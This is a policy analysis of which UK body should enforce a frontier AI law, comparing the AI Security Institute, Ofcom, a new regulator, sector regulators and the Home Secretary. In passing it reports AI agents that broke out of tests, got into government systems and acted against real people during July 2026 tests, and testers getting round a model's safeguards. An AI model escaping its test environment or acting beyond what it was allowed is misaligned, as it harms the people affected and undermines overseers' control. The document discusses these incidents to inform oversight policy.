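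The day before the committee reported, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggested in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute should rely less on early access to models. They suggested that it should instead do more research on neglected problems, such as how to trace what an AI agent has done, and help build up the private companies that test AI.

Developers have said more about what the rules should be than about who should enforce them, and none of the leading developers appears to have taken a public position on whether the Institute should. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

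Ministers have been just as vague. In August, Narayan was open to a law requiring developers to allow tests before release, but ITPro reports that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". The tasks Burnham gave the Institute on 30 November, such as drafting international standards, need no enforcement powers. The Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, do not appear to have said publicly whether they want to run a regulator. Officials rarely lobby for new powers in public, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

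### ControlAI's proposal

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the Institute into a licensing body. A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and would have to explain how it would shut the system down if the risks became unacceptable. Data centres and cloud companies that could perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second would also need a licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. Companies that developed applications on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, which they would get automatically unless they significantly increased what the model could do.

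The first two thresholds are far apart. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ calculations a second would need just over three years to reach 10²⁵, so the second licence would cover many sites that could not train a frontier model alone in any useful time. This might help catch a developer that split training between several sites, but it would also give the Institute a lot of routine licensing work.

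The regulator could also enforce four bans, even against models below the thresholds. Three would prohibit developers from building AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, escapes its environment or improves other AI. The fourth would prohibit them from building a system with worrying capabilities unless they could make a robust case that it was safe. A new AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

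The leading developers already use their models to help build the next ones, so the ban on AI that improves AI would bring the regulator into conflict with them immediately. ControlAI may well see that conflict as the purpose of the law, but it would be a difficult start for a regulator that also wanted those developers to talk to it openly.

ControlAI presented the change as one the government had already promised, because ministers had said they would make the Institute a statutory body. But statutory status is the smallest of the three changes, and ControlAI treated it as the largest. An advisory body whose purpose is set out in an Act is very different from a regulator that can shut down a company's models.

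### Would a single body be quicker and cheaper?

Using the Institute instead of a new body would be practical because Britain already has a well-funded team that can test frontier models, though ControlAI does not argue for this choice at length. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, claims that the UK has already built the watchdog that American technology leaders say they want.

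The claim is fair about testing. But a regulator also has to investigate companies, keep evidence in a form a court will accept, and hear a company's side before punishing it. There is no sign that the Institute has the staff for this, so it would have to hire them, as a new regulator would. ControlAI's plan would also require people to check the customer records of data centres, which has little to do with testing a model.

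An Institute with enforcement powers could act on its own findings without first passing them to another body. If the Institute found a dangerous capability in a model a week before its release, a separate regulator would have to receive the results, understand them and decide whether to trust them before it could act.

The handover, though, would probably take less time than the formal hearing a company would normally get before any body could order it to stop a release. The Institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement, but no law required it to give the company such a hearing first. Parliament could reduce both delays without putting the two jobs in one organisation, by allowing short interim orders in emergencies and requiring the Institute to pass on urgent findings at once.

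The shortage of specialists is a better argument for a single body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the Institute's technical staff its most critical asset, and note that it has recruited them despite paying less than private companies. A new regulator would look for the same people, and might well hire its first staff from the Institute.

But the regulator would not have to duplicate the AI Security Institute's laboratory. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that regulators could share the tools and infrastructure the AI Security Institute builds and the information it gathers from developers. The regulator would then need only enough experts to question results, a much smaller team than it takes to produce them.

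Private companies could also do some of the checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to help define what makes a testing company trustworthy, particularly for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the companies that qualify. But private testers have customers to please. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising the state's governor has recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire their own. A British law would need a similar provision, or private testers would depend on developers' goodwill about as much as the Institute does now.

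### Would developers still cooperate?

The main objection to giving the Institute enforcement powers is that developers would tell it less. At present, a developer has fairly little to lose by letting the Institute find a weakness. Xander Davies of the Institute said in The Indian Express that, in response, developers "actually strengthen their system with us". If the same finding could lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers would want to review everything first, and its engineers might stop volunteering their concerns.

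The Institute would still need some goodwill from developers even if it could compel access, though supporters of enforcement could argue otherwise. An Act could require a developer to provide a particular model by a particular date, with its filters off. The Institute might then see more models but learn less about each one, because the law could not easily make engineers mention odd results they weren't asked about, and outside testers might not know to look for them.

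However, voluntary cooperation also has problems, as the interruption to the Institute's access in September 2026 showed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, and conclude that the Institute can no longer take access for granted.

Ritchie expects companies to have less reason to share their models as the models become more dangerous. If the Institute warns a company about a new risk and the company releases the model anyway, people harmed by it could use the warning as evidence of negligence. Some companies may therefore prefer not to share their models. The objection that developers would share less with an enforcer is sensible, but it rests on judgement because nobody seems to have measured how much less they would share.

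A separate regulator would not remove the problem either, because a developer that fears a fine will care where the Institute's results end up, whichever body issues the penalty. Ritchie would strictly limit what the Institute could pass to the regulator, and says that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, wanted the AI Security Institute to have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators so that they could hold developers to their commitments. DSIT said in 2023 that the AI Security Institute would share its findings with regulators where appropriate, so developers have never been promised complete secrecy.

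Under strict limits on what the Institute can share, the regulator might not learn of a danger the Institute had already found. If the Institute shared everything, developers would have much the same reason to be guarded with it as if it issued the fines itself. It might work better for the Institute to keep ordinary findings confidential but have a duty to tell the regulator about any that showed a serious danger to the public. Developers would still be wary of the Institute, but they would know in advance which results would reach the regulator.

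### Staff, evidence and independence

The weakest objection is that some of the Institute's researchers might leave if it became an enforcer. They might have to spend weeks preparing a witness statement and wait for a case to end before publishing. But there is no public survey of the staff, and the new powers could also attract people. Researchers who joined because they were worried about AI might be glad if developers had to act on their results. Separate teams for testing and enforcement would also limit the disruption.

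A harder problem is that the Institute would be judging its own evidence if it enforced the rules. Its results often need interpretation. Anthropic, for example, could reasonably have disputed what Mythos Preview's simulated attacks meant for real companies. If the Institute had to decide whether such a result broke a legal limit, it would also be deciding whether its own test was good enough.

As a regulator, the Institute might even have to investigate itself. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that escapes its environment would arguably have covered the Institute's own tests in July 2026, when agents acted against real people and organisations. An outside regulator could have investigated that incident as it would a developer's.

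Other regulators, including Ofcom, both gather evidence and decide cases. Companies can appeal Ofcom's decisions to a tribunal. The medicines regulator tests batches of vaccines in its own laboratories. Parliament could set up the Institute in a similar way, with different staff for testing and for decisions, and a right of appeal for developers. But the methods for testing frontier AI are newer and less established than those for testing vaccines, and are still changing, so a second opinion from outside the regulator would be more useful for AI than for vaccines.

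The Institute's position inside government is another difficulty. 10 Downing Street describes how Burnham asked the Institute to publish its November letter to him. That was a reasonable request to make of a research unit, but a regulator deciding whether to stop an American company's model should not have to worry about a minister who wants that company to invest in Britain.

ControlAI proposed an "independent" British regulator but also placed it under DSIT. It may only have meant that DSIT would sponsor the regulator, as it then sponsored Ofcom. ControlAI's US proposal is clearer, because it puts the new agency outside the Department of Commerce.

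The objection is to giving enforcement powers to the AI Security Institute in its present form. Parliament could address this with a well-drafted Act that made the Institute independent as well as giving it powers. But the Tony Blair Institute notes that an earlier government unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was meant to become independent and never did, and argues that this made it less effective. The AI Security Institute would benefit from independence even without new powers, since ministers may one day dislike a test result.

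### The National Cyber Security Centre as a model

Britain already separates technical advice from enforcement in cyber security. The NCSC is a technical authority, a public body that gives expert advice but doesn't enforce rules. Sector regulators judge whether organisations such as power companies and hospitals have protected their systems properly, and can fine those that haven't. They can use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes what a well-protected organisation should be able to do.

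Most of the NCSC's influence comes from advice. On 15 April 2026, two ministers warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The accompanying advice directed smaller businesses to the NCSC's tools and larger ones to a government code of practice (summarised in Cyber Exchange, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Ordinary businesses could ignore this advice, but operators of essential services also have legal duties that a regulator can enforce.

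The separation also lets an organisation ask for help without going straight to the body that might fine it. In an agreement with the ICO, the NCSC has promised not to share what an organisation tells it in confidence without first seeking that organisation's consent. The arrangement resembles Ritchie's proposal for the Institute, and it suggests that a technical body can keep companies' trust while regulators use its standards.

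But the comparison has limits, most obviously that cyber security has regulators who can act on the NCSC's advice and frontier AI does not.

The NCSC also has an easier relationship with the organisations it advises. A hospital wants to keep attackers out, so it has good reason to welcome help. The Institute looks for faults in a product that a company is about to sell, and a bad result could delay the launch. The hospital is also in Britain, where a regulator can inspect it, while most leading AI developers are based abroad.

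Finally, the NCSC has its own sources of information because it is part of GCHQ, which gathers intelligence on attackers. The Institute learns most of what it knows about unreleased closed models through their developers, so it has a much greater need than the NCSC for a legal right to inspect products. Parliament could give the Institute that right and let another body impose fines.

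## Should Ofcom or a new regulator enforce a frontier AI law?

If Parliament keeps the AI Security Institute out of enforcement, it can give the job to a new regulator, to Ofcom, to the regulators that already oversee particular industries, or to a minister. A Commons committee recommended a new regulator in November 2026, two months after a joint committee of MPs and peers called for a broader one. The government has not committed to either.

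### The Commons committee's proposal

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Labour MPs hold seven of its eleven seats, so ministers can't easily dismiss the proposal as an opposition idea.

The committee argues that people and businesses will not use AI widely unless they trust it, and that agents which broke out of tests and got into government systems have damaged that trust. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this does not measure how much regulation would contribute. The committee is more convincing about the weakness of voluntary testing. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute sees a new model before release, that developers disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the Institute and a company disagree about whether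 a model is safe.

Former employees of AI companies told the committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A regulator that heard only from management would miss what the company's staff know.

The table sets the committee's ten gaps beside the remedies that fit them. Who would act is partly an interpretation.

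| What is missing | Remedy | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| **Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk** | Limits fixed in advance | Ministers |
| **Legal power to access models** | Meaningful access for independent evaluators | Developers of designated high-risk systems |
| **Independent checks of safety claims** | Power to require verification | The new regulator |
| **Controls on training, testing and internal use** | Power to pause high-risk training and tests | The new regulator |
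| **Safety evidence before release** | Assessments that outsiders scrutinise | Developers |
| **Compulsory incident reporting** | Reports of incidents and near misses | Developers |
| **Power to stop a model** | Power to delay or prohibit release, or suspend a service | The new regulator |
| **Safeguards for irreversible release** | Power to prohibit release beforehand | The new regulator |
| **Liability and redress** | Clear responsibility along the supply chain | Parliament and the courts |
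| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Protected ways to report concerns | Ministers |

The regulator could step in while a developer was still training a model, which no British regulator has a general power to do now. Developers would also need a fresh assessment whenever a model's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. That rule would have helped with GPT-5.5. The Institute broke the model's safeguards, OpenAI then changed them, and the Institute could not verify the final version.

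Under the committee's division of work, ministers decide which risks society should accept, the Institute supplies the technical evidence, and the regulator enforces the resulting requirements. The regulator would have little to enforce until ministers had set limits on those risks. Ministers have had the power since April 2026 to extend illegal content duties to chatbots and have apparently not yet produced draft regulations, so an Act would need a deadline for ministers to set the first limits.

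A limit also has to be precise enough to apply to a test result. If ministers ruled out "serious help with a biological attack", the regulator and the developer would argue about what counted as serious. Ministers could instead set a pass mark on a named test, but the test might be out of date within months.

In its summary, the committee does not discuss Ofcom or any other existing regulator as a candidate to enforce the law. It acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The power to pause training would therefore cover relatively little of the world's frontier training, though it would matter for any developer that trained frontier models in Britain.

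The committee wants the law in the next parliamentary session. According to Mondaq, the King's Speech that opens that session will come in late 2027 at the earliest. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has already spent more than a year in Parliament, and Ofcom needed about 17 months after the Online Safety Act passed to bring the first safety duties into force. An AI law that took as long at each stage would not bind anyone until about 2030, whichever body enforced it.

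### A regulator for every use of AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from different harms. Over ten evidence sessions, it heard about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and face recognition used in public places without consent. Most of these systems are probably far less advanced than frontier AI.

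In its report of 14 September, the committee asked for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a regulator that people could contact with any concern about AI. It would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and penalise companies. Duties would be heavier for riskier systems, and Parliament would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses using their products, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

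The business and human rights committees both want a new regulator with powers to act before AI systems are released. The human rights committee's proposed regulator could test new systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). The committees seem to differ on who makes policy. The business committee wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, while Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, wants the regulator to "set policy" as well as enforce it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

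Ludlam and colleagues, writing for the law firm Brabners, doubt that one regulator can cover every sector. AI raises different problems in a hospital and a solicitor's office, and a central body might lack the specialist knowledge for either. This matters less for frontier models, because the same model may be used in both. But if a central body had a frontier team, managers with a backlog of other work would be tempted to move the team's staff onto it, since complaints about recruitment software would arrive every day while a dangerous model might appear a few times a year.

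The government has already told the human rights committee that it will keep the current framework under review, without committing to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for the Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The business committee may well get a similar answer in January, though its narrower proposal would be easier for ministers to accept.

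### Powers for the Home Secretary

Sobel has also introduced his own bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It is a Private Member's Bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister, and such bills rarely become law.

ControlAI, which also proposed turning the Institute into a regulator, has published a full draft of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, though the version before Parliament may differ. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, which closely follows the maximum in the Online Safety Act.

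The draft gives the powers to the Home Secretary and does not create a regulator. The Home Secretary's department runs neither the Institute nor general AI policy. The Home Secretary could use regulations to delegate enforcement to a public authority, such as Ofcom or a new body, but would remain responsible for enforcement.

Under ControlAI's proposal, inspectors could enter business premises, test a model without the developer watching, and forbid the developer from keeping the details of the test. A developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass, so the other proposals would do well to include a similar rule.

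The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction if one of four skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The skills are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The Home Secretary could do this even if the developer had broken no rules. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The draft sets out no appeal process, so a developer who wanted to challenge a direction would presumably have to ask a court for judicial review.

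This would be a very quick way to stop a release, but it would depend on the judgement of one politician. A Home Secretary might overreact to an alarming headline, or hesitate because colleagues wanted the company to build a data centre.

The rest of the draft goes well beyond emergencies. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving any of the four skills, even though a model that is better at breaking into networks can also help defend them. Intentionally working to automate AI research, which the leading developers already do to some extent, would be a crime. The draft also needs more work as legislation. For instance, the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

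In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's Bill, but the government did not think it was the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November, but there is no sign that it took place. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). If that is right, MPs cannot have debated Sobel's Bill there on the 13th.

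### What Ofcom would bring

None of these proposals names Ofcom as the enforcer, and neither do the earlier ones from ControlAI, Ritchie and the Tony Blair Institute. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee supported regulation through existing bodies, and mentioned Ofcom in particular when it complained about those bodies' funding. But the committee was discussing how to regulate AI across the economy, and did not suggest that Ofcom should decide whether a developer could release a model.

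*GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, cites Ofcom's role under the Online Safety Act as an example of regulation through statutory duties and codes of practice. The example supports Ofcom's methods, which a new regulator could copy, but it does not nominate Ofcom itself.

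The fairly good case for Ofcom therefore has to rest on what it already does. Ofcom can demand documents, have a company run a specified test, appoint an outside expert and impose fines. Parliament would have to write new duties for developers, since these powers apply to online services, but it could reuse much of the existing enforcement system. Ministers did something similar for chatbots in less than four months, though only by giving themselves a power to make rules later.

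Ofcom also has lawyers and investigators who have taken cases through to a final decision. This experience would be valuable because the first developer to receive an order would probably challenge it, and would have far more money for lawyers than the average pornography site Ofcom investigates. A new regulator would still be learning how to run an investigation, and some of the world's richest companies would be looking for its mistakes.

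Once Ofcom's fee system is working, it could make developers pay for their own supervision. A team of 60 would cost about £8 million a year at Ofcom's average spending per member of online safety staff. Split equally among eight developers, that is about £1 million each, a trivial amount for the largest. The estimate assumes the Institute would still do the expensive testing.

Several frontier developers, including Google and Meta, already deal with Ofcom because they run regulated services. In November, Ofcom and three other regulators issued statements about Meta's UK launch of Muse, a personal AI agent. Anthropic has less history with Ofcom, so the advantage of existing relationships varies between companies.

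The investigation of X over Grok shows what Ofcom might gain from a wider remit. That case could not extend to the chatbot's developer. If Ofcom had also enforced duties on frontier developers, it could have investigated both X's moderation and the model's training, and ordered a change wherever it would work best. A separate AI regulator would have to open its own case and ask the company for much of the same evidence.

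This advantage may be slightly smaller than the Grok case suggests. Ofcom knows the harm of sexual images well, but a frontier AI law would mainly concern capabilities such as hacking and help with weapons. A problem that begins with a hacking tool may never involve a social network.

### Where Ofcom fits badly

This would be a bad time to give Ofcom a frontier AI law to enforce, because its workload is already growing. It regulates more than 100,000 companies for online safety, and the government wants to bar under-16s from social media in spring 2027. New chatbot duties may follow, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make Ofcom a joint regulator of data centres. More staff would help, but senior managers would still have to divide their attention. Online safety would probably get more of it, because parents write to their MPs about what their children see online, while hardly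 anyone writes about what a model did in a simulated network.

Ofcom's record of acting slowly in complicated cases also counts against it, although Parliament wrote some of the procedures that slow it down. For example, after Ofcom finishes writing a code of practice, the remaining steps take at least two months, which is a long time when models' cyber skills are improving so fast. A frontier AI law would need a quicker procedure, and Parliament could write one for Ofcom as easily as for a new body.

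Ofcom's online safety staff are used to looking for harm to the people who use a service, and that would be harder to change. A frontier model can be dangerous before it has any users, and the victims of a cyber-attack may never have heard of the model. Ofcom knows something about attacks from its work on telecoms networks, but it looks at them from the defender's side. It would need new staff for the core of the job, so its large existing workforce would be less of an advantage.

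Ofcom's existing work also involves it in arguments about free speech. Its investigation of X covers the company's duties on freedom of expression as well as illegal content. If Ofcom told X's sister company to hold back a model, the company could present a dispute about cyber-attacks as another attempt at censorship. Ministers took care to keep the Institute out of such arguments when they renamed it in 2025. A new regulator could also stay out of them, though any order restricting a popular chatbot would cause some argument about free speech.

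Using one regulator for both online safety and frontier AI would also complicate every dispute with a company. Ofcom depends on informal cooperation from Google and Meta for much of its progress on online safety. It might hesitate to risk that goodwill in a dispute over an AI model, or go easier on a children's safety problem while negotiating with the same company about a model. This is speculation, but a regulator responsible only for frontier AI would not face that trade-off.

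### What a new regulator would cost

A new regulator would cost little compared with the size of the industry it oversaw. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which covers discrimination across the whole economy, had a budget of £17.1 million in early 2026. A similar amount might well be enough for a frontier regulator, which would deal with a handful of developers and could leave the laboratory work to the Institute. The comparison is rough, because the regulator would have to pay more for technical staff and might face expensive court cases.

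The Institute's history suggests that government can build a technical team quickly. About ten months after ministers set up its predecessor, the Institute was testing models before their release. Ofcom had received money for online safety for three years before the Act passed and still needed another 17 months to bring in the first duties. Writing and consulting on rules took much of that time, and a new regulator would have to do both too. Ofcom therefore has less of a head start than its size suggests, especially if ministers hired the new regulator's first staff while the bill was still in Parliament.

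But the Institute did not have to enforce anything in those first ten months. A regulator needs people who can write an order that will survive an appeal, and those people need time to learn a new law. A new regulator could borrow some of them from Ofcom, though Ofcom would probably be reluctant to lend them.

A regulator with so few companies to oversee might also grow too close to them. Its staff would talk to the same few policy teams every week, and some would hope to work for those companies later. The Institute already has this problem. Parliament could require staff to wait before joining a developer, but a long wait would put off the specialists the regulator most needed.

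### Leaving the duties with existing regulators

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly. Ministers still prefer this arrangement. In April 2026, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops an AI system with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that the UK believes the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament.

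The arrangement works quite well for products. Before the end of November, the Competition and Markets Authority had persuaded Meta to make Muse's terms fairer to British consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The authority did not need a new Act, because consumer law already covers unfair terms. A specialist AI regulator might have taken longer to notice the problem. But neither the authority nor the other regulators with an interest in Muse could have tested the underlying model and stopped its release.

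Several regulators told the human rights committee that they lacked resources more than legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. That is believable for work within their own fields. It doesn't apply to unreleased models, because Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission described no power to block a release, and more money would not give them that power.

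The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee supported sector regulation in 2024, but Greg Clark, its chair at the time, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. By that test, ministers have had a reason to legislate for frontier models since at least February 2026, when the three regulators gave their evidence.

Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes, as a compromise, an independent central body, set up by Act of Parliament, to bring the existing regulators together. It would check that they had enough money, and find and fill gaps between their remits. It might also lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which Parliament could make a legal entity. This would be a sensible way to deal with a product like Muse, which concerns four regulators at once. For frontier models, the central body would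 have to fill the gap itself, so it would in effect become the new regulator.

### A model that fails a test a week before release

Suppose the Institute finishes testing a new model on a Monday. With little help, the model can take control of a small power company's equipment, and the testers got round its safeguards in a day. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and still plans to release the model the following Monday. In the table, any new law is assumed to be in force already and to set a limit that the Institute believes the model has broken.

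| Design | Who finds out | Who decides | How fast | If the developer is American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present voluntary system** | The Institute, then ministers | The developer | At once, if the developer agrees | Ministers can only persuade |
| **Business committee's regulator** | The Institute, then the regulator | The regulator, applying ministers' limit | Days, if the Act allows interim orders | It could prohibit release in the UK |
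| **Human rights committee's regulator** | The regulator, from its own tests or the Institute's | The regulator | Depends on the Act | It could prohibit release in the UK |
| **Home Secretary** | The Home Office, from inspectors or the Institute | The Home Secretary | Days | No offence if the work is wholly abroad |
| **Ofcom with its present procedures** | Ofcom, from the Institute or the developer | Ofcom | Probably more than two weeks | Fines, and a court order to block the service |
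| **Sector regulators** | Each regulator, probably after release | Each regulator, for its own industry | Weeks or months | They can act on its British customers |

Today the Institute would warn ministers, and someone senior would call the company. Burnham has made such calls. Two days before giving evidence to MPs on 30 November, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and what governments should do, according to 10 Downing Street. A call from the Prime Minister might well delay the release. If it didn't, the government would have no obvious legal way to stop the model.

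The Institute would pass the result to the business committee's regulator on Monday afternoon. The regulator would hear the developer's objections on Tuesday or Wednesday and could order a delay by Friday. It would need some engineers of its own to judge whether the developer was right that the test was unrealistic. An interim order of two or three weeks would give the Institute time to repeat the test under conditions both sides accepted. Without the power to make interim orders, the regulator would have to finish a full hearing before it could order a delay, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

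Ofcom would have this difficulty if Parliament extended Ofcom's present procedures to models without changing them. In past cases it has given companies 10 or 20 working days to reply to a provisional decision. Even if Ofcom issued its provisional decision on the Monday of the test result, the shorter period would end a week after the release and the longer one three weeks after it. Ofcom can ask a court for an urgent interim order, but that restricts access to a service and is not designed to hold back a model. Parliament could give Ofcom a better emergency power, which would make it about as fast as a new regulator.

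The Home Secretary could act within days under ControlAI's draft. The model can attack infrastructure, one of the four listed skills, so the Home Secretary would have reasonable grounds to fear a material risk to national security. Nobody would have to prove the developer had broken a rule. The developer would get written grounds but no guaranteed hearing beforehand.

Sector regulators would probably do least in the first week. After the release, the energy regulator could usefully tell power companies to strengthen their defences, and the financial regulators could warn banks. But each would respond to the same model separately, and none could make the developer withdraw it.

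Every design for a regulator is weaker when the developer is American. A British regulator could fine the company, forbid it to offer the model in the UK and perhaps have its service blocked. But the company could still release the model in the United States, where somebody could use it to attack a British power company. The ban would stop British customers from using the model, but it wouldn't do much to protect British targets. It would achieve even less if the developer had already published the model for anyone to download.

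The Home Secretary's powers would be weak against developers abroad, because ControlAI's draft makes no one guilty of an offence for work carried out wholly outside the UK. A developer that trained its model in Texas and released it from California could probably ignore an emergency direction, unless a substantial part of the work took place in Britain.

A British ban might still persuade a company to delay a model's release everywhere, because it would not want to explain to customers in other countries why British officials considered the model too dangerous to sell. The effect would depend on how convincing the evidence was. Companies already release some models late in Britain or not at all, so losing the British market for a few weeks might not worry them.

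The American government could do far more, but it might not want to. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He would be unlikely to hold back an American model at a British regulator's request, though he might act if his own officials reached the same conclusion. The business committee wants ministers to publish within three months their aims for Britain's G20 presidency, including cooperation on high-risk releases. The committee also insists that these talks must not delay safeguards at home, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

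The case also assumes that the Institute had the model in time to test it, which was not true of Mythos 5.1. A new law could require developers to give access. But if the White House had told the company to refuse, the regulator would spend the week arguing about access while the release went ahead.
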